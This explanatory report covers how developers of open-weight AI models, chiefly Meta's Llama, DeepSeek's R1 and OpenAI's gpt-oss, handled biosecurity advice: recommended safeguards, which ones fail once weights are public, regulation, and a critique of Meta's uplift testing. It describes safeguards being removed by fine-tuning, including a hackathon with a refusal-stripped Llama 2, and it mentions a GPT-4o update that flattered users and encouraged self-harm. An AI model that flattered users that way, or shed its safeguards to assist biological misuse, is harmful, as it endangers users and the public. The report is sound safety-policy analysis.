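# How developers of open-weight AI models have handled biosecurity advice

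## What is an open-weight release, and what have biosecurity experts advised developers to do?

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, so that anyone can download and run it. Meta has released its Llama models this way. The Chinese company DeepSeek did the same with its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, as did OpenAI with two models named gpt-oss that August. Biosecurity specialists, who work to prevent accidental and deliberate outbreaks of disease, have offered advice on such releases since at least early 2024. A model that knows biology well can help a vaccine laboratory. It might also help someone who wants to start an epidemic, and a developer who has published the weights can do little to stop them.

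During training, the developer's computers process an enormous quantity of text and adjust billions of numbers, called weights, to improve the model's predictions. The finished weights are saved as a file. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a study from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, points out that many "open" releases consist of this file and little else, since the company withholds the training data and often the full code. Outsiders can use and change such a model but cannot rebuild it from scratch, so "open-weight" describes it better than "open-source".

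Most people use AI through hosted models. As Kim (2026) explains in *The Open-Weight Problem*, a user of ChatGPT or Claude sends in a prompt and gets back a response, while the model stays on someone else's machines. The company offering a hosted model can refuse a user or withdraw the model at any time. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model and modify it, and the developer can't recall the copies.

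Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on far less data than the original training used, and it can alter the model's skills or its refusals. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, in its *Response to NTIA RFC on Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), gives a harmless example of how other people can add capabilities that the original developer never supplied. Researchers trained Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model, on open-access papers from the medical database PubMed and reported that it then did better than existing open medical models.

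### The case for publishing weights

That freedom to modify is also the main attraction of open weights. *The Use of Open Models in Research*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, found that most of the studies it examined that fine-tuned a model or inspected its internal workings needed the weights. Researchers who worked with closed models did almost nothing except send prompts and read the answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) credits the release of R1 with making independent safety studies of a near-frontier model possible. The Johns Hopkins center only partly accepts this argument, because a company can also give outside experts special access to a closed system.

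Scientists use these models heavily. According to *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a count of the models in research papers that use language models, 44 percent of the 2026 papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one. Among papers that used several families, 87 percent included at least one open-weight family. Llama's share has been shrinking, while Qwen, a mostly open-weight Chinese family, has grown quickly.

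The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a US government agency, also argued in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that open weights let small companies, nonprofits and individuals build on work they could not have paid for themselves. Özcan and colleagues cite a count of nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects on the software platform GitHub in 2024, almost double the year before, with many new contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. They concede that direct evidence of economic benefit is still thin. The privacy benefit is easier to establish, because a hospital that runs a model on its own computers need not send patient records to an AI company. However, the same arrangement prevents the company from seeing what a malicious user does.

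### Why biology worries the advisers

Biological knowledge is dual-use: it can help people protect against harm or cause it. SecureBio, a nonprofit research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, stresses in *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* that nearly all use of AI in biology is legitimate and that only a small part of biological knowledge needs to be restricted. In a submission to the US government, *Request for Information by NIST on its E.O. 14110 Responsibilities*, SecureBio researchers Esvelt, Gopal and Jeyapragasan (2024) wrote that AI could let less skilled people attempt what once took expert training, and could also increase the harm that skilled people can do. The Johns Hopkins center put pandemics ahead of other AI dangers because it thought agencies should spend their limited time on the most catastrophic outcomes first.

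Researchers usually measure how much a model helps by its uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources, such as the internet. They compare a group given the model with a similar group given only a search engine. Early studies found no clear effect. A 2024 study by RAND, a US policy research institute, found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. The Johns Hopkins center reports that in OpenAI's own experiment, experts with GPT-4 scored higher on all five measures of planning, but the differences were not statistically significant. The center also noted that these studies were small and that none had tested a model deliberately trained on relevant material. Even a competent plan does not give someone the skill and equipment to carry it out.

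Those results describe models that are now several generations old. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), also published by RAND, concluded that existing models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. SecureBio estimates that open-weight models lag closed ones by around four months, so a capability that appears in a closed model is likely to reach open-weight models soon after. The advice has nevertheless remained fairly measured. A RAND report of August 2026, which Axios covered in *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), described the risk as "potentially catastrophic yet manageable" and proposed nine strategies for reducing it.

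Advisers disagree about whether developers should assess a model's absolute risk or its marginal risk. Absolute risk is all the risk the model poses, regardless of what else is available. Marginal risk is the risk its release adds beyond that posed by models and information already available, and people dispute its size.

### What the advisers recommended

The fullest list of advice is in the US AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a second public draft. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. The guidance is voluntary and addressed mainly to developers. It was based partly on an executive order by President Biden, which President Trump rescinded in the month the draft appeared.

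Other advice is narrower. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, proposed access rules for specialised biological software in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026). Crook and Pannu (2026) set out five levels of control for the data that train biological models, after more than 100 researchers at a conference in Asilomar had endorsed such controls. Both proposals apply to general models such as Llama or gpt-oss only by analogy. SecureBio has published rules for its own work as an outside tester.

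| Measure | What the developer does | Who advised it |
|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Measures what the model can do in biology before the public gets it | Esvelt and colleagues; U.S. AI Safety Institute |
| Test modified versions | Repeats the tests on copies fine-tuned as a hostile user might fine-tune them | Esvelt and colleagues; Casper and colleagues |
| Use outside testers | Gives independent specialists enough access to reach their own findings | SecureBio; U.S. AI Safety Institute |
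| Remove hazardous training data | Filters out material that would teach dangerous skills | U.S. AI Safety Institute; Casper and colleagues; Crook and Pannu for biological models |
| Train refusals | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | U.S. AI Safety Institute; SecureBio |
| Filter and monitor use | Screens prompts and answers, and blocks abusive accounts | U.S. AI Safety Institute |
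| Vet users | Checks who is asking before granting riskier capabilities | Esvelt and colleagues; U.S. AI Safety Institute; NTI for biological tools |
| Release in stages | Offers a hosted version or limited access first, and the weights later | U.S. AI Safety Institute; Casper and colleagues |
| Withhold weights above a threshold | Keeps the model closed if tests show too much capability | Esvelt and colleagues; Özcan and colleagues, as part of a tiered scheme |

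Filters, monitoring and account bans are system-level safeguards, which a company runs on its own machines, outside the model. Refusal training and data removal are model-level safeguards, which shape the weights themselves and are therefore part of every copy. A downloaded model has no system-level safeguards unless its new owner adds them, so an open-weight developer has to rely much more on what it does before release.

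This is why experts emphasize testing modified versions of a model. Esvelt and colleagues proposed evaluating a model twice, once with its safeguards in place and once after fine-tuning had removed them. They suggested that standards might bar open release if the safeguarded version stayed below a danger threshold but the altered version crossed it. The AI Safety Institute likewise told evaluators to get the best performance they could from a model, including by fine-tuning it, and to allow for attackers with more time or money than the evaluators had. It also suggested leaving a margin of safety between the risk a developer estimates before release and the risk the model may actually pose, since attackers keep learning how to misuse a model after its release. It recommended a wider margin where the harm would be severe or the estimate is uncertain.

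Few developers seem to work this way. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models, released between the start of 2025 and April 2026, against four evaluation practices it defined. One family met all four, and most met none. Many of the models came out before these criteria were written, so the results are better evidence of what developers usually do than of whether they ignored advice.

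"Outside testing" can range from a short trial of the finished product to a full investigation, and SecureBio's rules are an example of the more demanding kind. The organisation asks for a version close to the one the public will use, and for versions without safety filters or safety training. It refuses funding that depends on the results. Developers may ask it to remove confidential business information from a report, but not unfavourable findings.

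SecureBio sorts biological questions by who should get an answer. It advises that models refuse to answer the most dangerous questions for anyone, and always answer harmless ones, including those that only sound alarming. For research knowledge that falls between these, models should answer verified scientists but not the general public. This middle category depends on someone checking users' credentials, as does the AI Safety Institute's vetting scheme. The scheme calls for basic identity checks for capabilities with modest potential for misuse, and for proof of an institutional post and closer monitoring for riskier ones.

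The advice on withholding weights is the most cautiously worded, and none of these advisers called for a general ban. In March 2024, the Johns Hopkins center asked the government to consider mandatory limits where the risks of open access exceed the benefits. It also wanted the government to prepare narrow export controls for possible later use, but expressly did not propose imposing them then. Later that year, in its *Response to AISI Chem-Bio AI Model RFI* (2024), it asked for guidelines on sharing the weights of biological models with worrying capabilities. NTIA advised the government to monitor risks but not to impose restrictions immediately. The AI Safety Institute left the acceptable level of risk to each organisation's risk tolerance, so a company can follow the institute's procedure and still publish a model that another company would have kept closed.

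### Five kinds of response

A developer has *adopted* a recommendation if public evidence shows that it carried out the measure in substance. It has *partly adopted* one if it did some of what the advisers asked, for instance by testing a fine-tuned version without letting outsiders check the work. A recommendation is *declined with reasons* if the developer has publicly explained why it would not follow it. The AI Safety Institute foresaw that a company might prefer another practice, and said the company can document why that practice works at least as well.

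*No public response* means that the public record contains neither action nor explanation. *Inapplicable* means that the measure requires control the developer no longer has. A research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a policy research center at George Mason University, complained in a personal comment on the institute's first draft that an open-source developer could not meet several of its recommendations. The complaint is fair when the recommendation is to monitor strangers' computers. It does not apply to testing, data filtering or a staged release, which all come before the weights are published, and a company that also offers its model as a hosted service can still monitor that service. Labeling a measure inapplicable also does not excuse the developer, whose decision to publish the weights made the measure impossible.

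Silence is the response easiest to misread, because it does not show that a developer received advice and rejected it. SecureBio and the Johns Hopkins center sent their 2024 submissions to government agencies, not to Meta or DeepSeek. The AI Safety Institute's second draft came out in the same month as R1, and the 2026 papers appeared after both R1 and gpt-oss. Advisers and companies did sometimes meet. RAND and NTI held a workshop for biosecurity experts and model developers in Paris in February 2025, according to RAND's *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures*, but such a meeting does not show what any one company learned from it. A developer may also have run tests and kept the results private, which the institute permits where details are sensitive.

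Similarly, a company that ran a recommended test may have planned to run it anyway, so the test doesn't prove that the company was following the advice. But the institute also advised developers to publish regular reports on how they assess and manage misuse, so a company that discloses nothing has failed to follow at least that recommendation, whatever it did in private.

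## Which recommended safeguards stop working once the weights are public?

Whether a developer can still use a safeguard after publishing a model depends mostly on where the safeguard acts: before release, inside the weights or on the developer's own servers. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warned that determined attackers could fine-tune the models to get past their refusals, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

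The table below sorts the main recommendations by where they apply. The last column covers only downloaded copies, because a company that also hosts the model can keep its server-side protections on the hosted version. "Intact" means publication does not undo the measure. "Weakened" means users can reverse it in their own copies, and "lost" means the developer can no longer apply it to those copies.

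| Measure | Where it acts | What it does | What it needs | After release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Before release | Estimate what the model, or a fine-tuned version, could help someone do | A nearly finished model and skilled testers | Intact, though results can go out of date |
| Outside review | Before release | Lets independent specialists check the developer's conclusions | Early access, and time to act on the findings | Intact |
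| Delay | Before release | Leaves time for more tests or repairs | A developer willing to wait | Intact, but no longer available |
| Decision not to publish | Before release | Keeps the model on machines the developer controls | Restraint, and protection of the weights against theft | Intact if made in time, impossible afterwards |
| Removal of hazardous training data | Inside the weights | Keeps the model from learning dangerous material | Filtering before training starts | Weakened |
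| Refusal training | Inside the weights | Teaches the model to decline dangerous requests | Further training before release | Weakened |
| Input and output filters | Developer's servers | Block dangerous prompts and answers | Control of the machine that runs the model | Lost, unless whoever runs the copy installs them |
| Monitoring | Developer's servers | Reveals patterns of misuse across many requests | Records of use | Lost |
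| Account bans | Developer's servers | Cut off abusive users | User accounts | Lost |
| Vetted access | Developer's servers | Reserves sensitive functions for users with verified credentials | Identity checks and a way to lock functions | Lost |
| Later fixes | Developer's servers | Correct the model for every user at once | Control of every copy in use | Lost for existing copies |
| Recall | Developer's servers | Withdraws the model from everyone | Control of every copy in use | Lost |

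Outside review is only as useful as its timing allows. If reviewers find a serious problem a week before publication, the developer can postpone the release. If they find it a week later, they can warn the public, but the developer can't repair the copies. Test results also age, because a user may connect the model to new tools or train it further than the developer did. OpenAI did use delay. In July 2025 it postponed gpt-oss for additional safety testing, according to Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

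Withholding the weights is the only measure in the table that keeps all the others available. The developer must then also protect the weights from theft, since a thief can use them as freely as someone who downloaded them legally.

The two measures inside the weights are harder to classify. Every copy starts out with them, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them burdensome. Özcan and colleagues cite research in which users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for harmless purposes, and standard tests often failed to detect the change.

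### One dangerous request, hosted and downloaded

Suppose someone asks a hosted model for help with a dangerous biological task. The user first has to open an account, and if the company vets its users, an unverified account may lack functions that verified scientists can use. A filter then screens the prompt. If the prompt gets through, the model may refuse to answer because of its refusal training. If it answers, a second filter can block the answer before it reaches the user. (DeepSeek has reported safety results for R1 both with and without a filter of this kind.) The company may also log the exchange, so even if all the filters fail, its staff may later notice a pattern, close the account and correct the weakness for everyone.

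All of these layers can fail. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* (2026), a policy paper on open-weight models and biosecurity, grants that researchers have repeatedly gotten dangerous guidance from hosted models. It argues that filters and safety training still stop most unsophisticated users, and that the company hosting a model can log and examine all queries because they pass through its systems.

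Someone who downloads the weights doesn't need an account, and nobody checks their credentials. Their prompt goes directly to the model, because a user who wants a dangerous answer has no reason to install a filter. Refusal training is the first obstacle, and an unmodified copy may well refuse. But the user may have altered their copy or downloaded one that someone else had altered. If the model doesn't refuse, the quality of its answer depends on what it learned in training, so removing hazardous data from the training set may still help. No filter checks the answer, and the developer has no record that the conversation took place.

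### Why the developer cannot fix or recall a published model

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. If OpenAI found a similar fault in gpt-oss, it could publish a corrected version and take down the old one. That would make the faulty version harder to find, but anyone who had already downloaded it could keep using and sharing it.

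In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify each user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). The next day, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. Z.ai promoted it by promising borderless access, according to Lawfare.

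Both supporters and critics of open weights can cite this episode. Anthropic was able to stop all use of two models that officials considered dangerous, which Z.ai could not have done with GLM-5.2 once people had copied it. But Anthropic's customers lost tools they relied on through no fault of their own. A business that runs its own copy of a model doesn't face that risk, and that protection is part of what Z.ai was selling.

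A licence still formally applies after the weights are published, and it can forbid particular uses. Özcan and colleagues doubt that it achieves much. Meta's licence prohibited military use, yet Llama models were allegedly used for Chinese military purposes. A company might be able to sue a violator it can identify, but licence terms are unlikely to deter someone planning a biological attack in secret.

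### What a staged release can and cannot reveal

In a staged release, developers first host the model, so they can watch how people use it and strengthen its safeguards. If they find a serious problem, they can decide not to publish the weights.

However, developers can learn little from a hosted trial about what modified copies would do, because its users can't alter the weights. A developer can partly make up for this by letting users fine-tune the model on the developer's servers. Casper and colleagues note that a developer doing so would usually not want to block harmful training data, because the point is to observe realistic misuse before publication. In biology, that benefit would have to be weighed against the risk that the trial itself might give a malicious participant real help.

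Researchers are also studying technical compromises between hosting and publication, none of which is ready for a model like gpt-oss:

- **Splitting the model.** Users download part of the model and the developer keeps the rest on its servers. Attackers can easily reconstruct small withheld parts of small models, and researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to withhold. The constant traffic between the two parts also slows the model down.
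- **Locking it to hardware.** The model runs only on certain secure machines. Few people own such machines, and smaller developers may not be able to afford the system.
- **Encrypting it.** The developer publishes an encrypted model and retains the sole ability to encrypt users' inputs for it. Current methods can handle models with tens of millions of learned numbers, whereas gpt-oss-120b has about 117 billion.

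Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that developers might one day give the weights of the most capable models only to verified users, for approved purposes, much as some medical databases restrict access. Fewer people would then have a copy, but any of them could leak it, so the scheme would depend on the security and honesty of every user.

Staged release therefore improves the decision to publish the weights but doesn't make it easier to reverse. A model might cause no trouble during six months of hosted use, then become dangerous a year after publication when someone finds a better way to adapt it, and the developer would have no way to withdraw it.

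### What hosts, download platforms and DNA suppliers can still do

Many people use open-weight models without downloading them. They rent access from a company that runs a copy on its own servers. That company can filter prompts and answers, keep records and close accounts, which is most of what the original developer could have done. OpenAI's model card says businesses may need to add their own safeguards to match the protections on OpenAI's products. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), a Truth on the Market article that opposes export controls on AI, also argues that firms providing access to models are often the best placed to act.

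The weakness of safeguards applied by hosts is that a blocked user can look for a less careful host or run the model on a private computer. The smaller gpt-oss model runs on systems with 16 gigabytes of memory, which many ordinary laptops have, and the larger one fits on a single high-end chip. Hosts have more influence over the largest open models, which few individuals have the equipment to run.

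Download platforms have a different kind of control. Hugging Face, for example, can remove a model from its site or ban altered versions that break its rules. Policing the site is hard because it held more than 200,000 text-generating models by July 2025, according to Özcan and colleagues. Petropoulos and colleagues found thousands of versions there whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards, including hundreds based on gpt-oss.

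Better tools for tracing models could let a platform recognise a banned model that someone had uploaded again under a new name, although the platform still couldn't delete the copies on people's computers. Some methods compare the weights of two models to establish whether one descends from the other. Others embed an identifying mark in the weights, but Casper and colleagues report that designers still struggle to make such marks both hard to notice and hard to remove.

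DNA suppliers can intervene later, when a plan moves to the laboratory. Scientists often order custom-made DNA, and suppliers can check both the order and the customer before shipping. These checks work equally well whether the buyer took advice from a hosted model, a downloaded one or a textbook, which is why Petropoulos and colleagues want more rigorous screening. But screening can only catch plans that involve ordering custom-made DNA from a supplier that screens.

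Other physical oversight may also fail to catch what software controls miss. In January 2026, police and the FBI raided a house in Las Vegas and found laboratory equipment and bottles of unknown liquids. *Uncensorable, Unmonitorable, Uncontrollable* reports that the man linked to the house had also run an illegal laboratory in Reedley, California, which officials had discovered three years earlier. Officials had known of possible links to Las Vegas since 2023, but found the second laboratory only after a separate tip. The paper doesn't suggest that AI played any part.

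### How EU law treats open-weight models

The European Union's AI Act applies to open-weight models, with some exemptions. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that offering a model for download in the EU counts as placing it on the market, as does selling access to a hosted model. If a model has a genuinely free and open-source licence, its developer need not prepare technical documentation for regulators or for businesses that build on the model. A developer based outside the EU also need not appoint a representative there. Developers with these exemptions must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

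These exemptions do not apply to models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps, though a developer can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Under Recital 104 of the Act, an open licence alone does not exempt a developer from these duties.

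The threshold may still miss some relevant models. OpenAI reports that it trained gpt-oss-120b for 2.1 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H100 processors. An H100 can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in the 16-bit arithmetic commonly used for training. At that speed the total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴ operations, and real training runs are slower. The model therefore probably falls below the automatic threshold, in which case OpenAI would have no systemic-risk duties for it unless the Commission designated it.

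For models that do qualify, the EU's Code of Practice offers developers a voluntary way to show that they comply. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories must carry out a full risk assessment before they place a model on the market, and base their decision to go ahead on whether the risk is acceptable. Open-weight developers can do both, but the Code also calls for monitoring after release, which is much harder for them. Özcan and colleagues report that the Code recognises this problem and encourages open-weight developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to the businesses that use their models.

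The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. They include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A recall might force a developer to close its download page, but it could not retrieve copies that people had already downloaded. The rules for new models began to apply on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI published gpt-oss. DeepSeek's R1 and Meta's earlier Llama models were released before the rules began to apply, so the two companies have until August 2027 to comply for those models.

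Under the Commission's guidelines, people who modify a model take on a developer's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used in the original training. Fine-tuning typically uses a tiny fraction of that, so someone who removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result would probably not take on any of these obligations, although other laws might apply.

### US and Chinese policy in late 2026

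The United States has no general federal requirement that developers test open-weight models before release. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary system for reviewing advanced models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes classified tests run by the National Security Agency and a period for government review before release. The order expressly bars its use to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement" (quoted in UPI, *Trump signs voluntary executive order on artificial intelligence*).

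Even this voluntary review would leave out open-weight models. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, citing three people familiar with the plan, that it would cover only leading American products such as those of OpenAI and Anthropic. The White House had not published the framework at the time. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) that officials might still review open models later if their capabilities jumped.

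The review concerns cybersecurity, so the exemption matters less for biology than it first appears to. Biological testing is done under separate voluntary agreements between major developers and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (formerly the AI Safety Institute). The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) lists biosecurity and chemical weapons among the risks the center examines before release. A developer can publish a model without signing such an agreement.

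Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* objects to the exemption but also calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea". On this view, a developer should have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level whether or not it publishes the weights. This fits the classification above fairly well, since the measures that still work once the weights are public are ones a government could require of any developer beforehand.

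Congress has concentrated on competition with China. On 1 September 2026 it advanced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, which would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of models from foreign adversaries. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, attributed the bill to anxiety about China's progress. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a select committee on China warned American businesses about Chinese open-weight models. Their report stresses that such models are hard to trace because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product.

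As of mid-October, the federal government had not banned Chinese open-weight models and was instead limiting government purchases and supporting American alternatives, according to Zhou (2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In early December, the Business Software Alliance, a software industry trade group, urged lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*). New York and California have gone further than the federal government by passing laws on the most advanced models, but the law firm Pillsbury (2026) noted in June that a draft federal bill would temporarily override certain state AI laws.

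American rules also have limited reach. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and recommends that the US government make safer American ones a national priority. Such models might draw users away from riskier alternatives, but they would do little to stop a malicious user who is looking for the model with the fewest safeguards.

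China's main rules on generative AI, the 2023 Interim Measures, apply to both open and closed models. Özcan and colleagues say the rules deal mainly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights, and much less with problems specific to advanced AI. China's government also promotes open release. The House committees quote a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". They also mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could keep future weights from being published abroad, but it wouldn't affect the copies of R1 that people outside China have already downloaded.

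## What did Meta test before releasing its Llama models?

In July 2024 Meta published a controlled study of whether Llama 3 could help people plan a biological or chemical attack, and concluded that releasing the model carried little risk. Outside researchers had already run an experiment on its predecessor, Llama 2, and were much more worried by the results.

### The Llama 2 hackathon

In 2023, 17 people at an MIT hackathon pretended to be terrorists trying to obtain a dangerous virus. Some knew no biology, while others were graduate students in synthetic biology. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) had them give their requests to two versions of the largest Llama 2 model and make their malicious purpose as obvious as possible. The first version was Meta's own, with its refusal training intact.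 Other developers had altered the second to answer almost anything.

Meta's version refused nearly every openly malicious request, while the altered version nearly always tried to help. Participants had between one and three hours. None found everything they would have needed, though one came very close, and they lost much of their time to false information the models made up. All but one found the altered version much more helpful. The researchers had also trained that version further on some virology papers, but this did not appreciably change its abilities.

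Gopal and colleagues used the experiment to study the risks of future models. They reasoned that even Llama 2 would refuse sufficiently malicious requests as reliably as a much better safeguarded model would refuse subtler ones. Meta's version could therefore represent a future model with nearly perfect refusals, and the altered version could represent that same model after its weights became public. They concluded that publishing the weights of more capable models would spread the ability to acquire biological weapons "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. They proposed laws making developers liable for catastrophic misuse of weights they had published.

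The hackathon had no control group using only the internet. Every participant used a model and could also search the web, so the results can't show how much the models added. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, made the same criticism of a related 2023 study, whose lead author also worked on the hackathon. When participants missed an important piece of information, the researchers asked the altered model for it and found that it could answer. But the researchers already knew what to ask, and a novice might not.

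The comparison between the two versions doesn't need an internet group, so the objection doesn't affect it. Refusal training made a large difference to what participants got from Llama 2, and the altered copy no longer had it. The hackathon is therefore fairly good evidence that refusals in a published model are weak, but poor evidence about uplift.

### Meta's uplift study of Llama 3

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on the next generation, reports a study that did have an internet-only control group. Meta designed the study with specialists in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Teams of two had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. Teams outside the control group had Llama 3 as well as the internet.

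Meta connected the assisted teams' model to web search and to tools for running calculations and code, and gave it hundreds of relevant scientific papers to consult. A model on its own, like the one in the hackathon, is prone to inventing references, so a study that withheld ordinary tools would have underestimated what a determined user could do with the weights.

The teams with Llama 3 did not perform significantly better than those without it. Meta also analysed its two larger models separately, with 70 billion and 405 billion weights, and did the same for the biological and chemical scenarios. After specialists checked the results, Meta judged that the release had a "low risk" of increasing "ecosystem risk" from such attacks. Meta was judging marginal risk, so a model could pass even if it answered dangerous questions accurately, as long as people could have found the same answers with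 a search engine.

The result agreed with those of RAND and OpenAI, whose experiments had 45 and 100 participants, according to Peppin and colleagues.

### What "no significant uplift" can show

A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one as large. A small study can easily miss a real effect, so finding no significant difference doesn't show that the model gives no help. Meta tried to avoid this problem by running a preliminary study and a power analysis, which calculates how many teams a study needs to have a good chance of detecting an effect of a given size.

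A small study can reliably detect only large effects. By the usual formula, a study that compares two equal groups has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 2.8 × √(2/n) standard deviations, where n is the number of teams in each group. If 100 people worked in pairs, for example, each group would have 25 teams and that difference would be about 0.8 standard deviations. The typical team with the model would then have to beat nearly 80 percent of the teams without it. A study of this size would usually miss an improvement half as large, and would need four times as many teams to detect it reliably. Splitting the teams by model or by type of weapon makes the groups smaller still, so a null result in a subgroup is weaker evidence than the overall result.

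Average scores can also hide the most important cases. If a model greatly helped one team out of twenty but didn't help the rest, the average would barely change, but a biosecurity specialist would worry about that one team.

The six-hour limit probably made the model look less useful than it would be to someone with months to use it. But the teams only had to write plans, and Peppin and colleagues knew of no experiment linking better access to information with success in the later, physical stages of an attack.

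Meta's result was reasonable evidence that Llama 3, as tested in 2024, did not give a large average advantage in a short planning exercise. It could not rule out a modest advantage, and it has little bearing on later models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), a later uplift study, notes that some earlier studies had only eight to ten participants, and that they gave people less time than it did.

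### Which version did Meta test?

The Center for AI Policy made a more damaging criticism in *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* (2024), published three days after Meta released the 405-billion-weight model as part of Llama 3.1. The center, an American advocacy group that had drafted model legislation on AI, gave Meta credit for testing voluntarily. But as far as it could tell from the technical paper, Meta had tested only the version with safety training, which the center called "a closed-source safety test on an open-source AI system". It saw no evidence that Meta had checked whether the model could help with biological weapons once someone had removed its safeguards.

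If the center was right, the uplift result could mean either that Llama 3 lacked the knowledge to help or that it had the knowledge but refused. A lack of knowledge would still limit the model after release, at least until someone trained it further, but refusals would persist only for people who left their copy unmodified. This gap was foreseeable because the hackathon had shown nine months earlier how differently two versions of a Llama model could behave.

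The center's wording was cautious, and Meta may have run such a test without reporting it in the technical paper. Still, a developer that wants outsiders to rely on its conclusion has to tell them which version it tested. The question also matters to regulators because of the model's size. The center put its training at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, almost four times the amount at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk.

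RAND's criticism came at the end of 2025 and applied to the whole industry. Brent and McKelvey argued that developers' assessments relied too heavily on the assumption that laboratory work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing a task and find hard to put into words. If so, a model that can only produce text won't help a novice much. They thought this assumption, together with inadequate benchmarks, could create a false sense of security. They pointed to a Norwegian extremist who had managed complex chemical syntheses for a bomb, and argued that much of what a person needs to succeed at technical work can be put into words.

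Researchers held conversations with three models from 2024, including Llama 3.1 405B, and reported that the models gave accurate guidance on a difficult virological task. The other two were hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so Meta was the only one of the three developers that could not correct copies already in use.

Brent and McKelvey's findings and Meta's can both be true. A conversation led by experts can show that a model has certain knowledge, and an uplift study can show whether that knowledge made a measurable difference to its participants. Neither shows whether a novice could finish the work in a laboratory. But Brent and McKelvey's result makes it harder to explain Meta's null finding by saying that Llama knew too little.

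### Llama 4 and the 2025 framework

In February 2025, two months before it released Llama 4, Meta set out general rules for such decisions in its *Frontier AI Framework*. The framework defined levels of risk partly by how much a model would help someone cause a catastrophe. Meta promised to stop developing any model whose risk was critical and which it couldn't make safer. For models at the next level down, high risk, the framework prescribed "Do not release". This was close to the threshold that Esvelt and colleagues had asked for.

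Meta describes its biological testing of Llama 4 in more general terms than its testing of Llama 3. According to the model card, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that analyses companies' published policies, Meta carried out recurring red teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful answers. It worked with subject specialists and paid extra attention to chemical and biological weapons, among other critical areas. It used the lessons to improve its benchmarks and safety training.

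Red teaming of this kind helps find harmful requests that a model fails to refuse. It doesn't measure how much better people do with the model than without it, and a developer can fix every failure its testers find without learning what an altered copy would do. The description also leaves the Center for AI Policy's question unanswered, because it doesn't specify whether testers used a version without safety training.

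### How Meta changed its release rules

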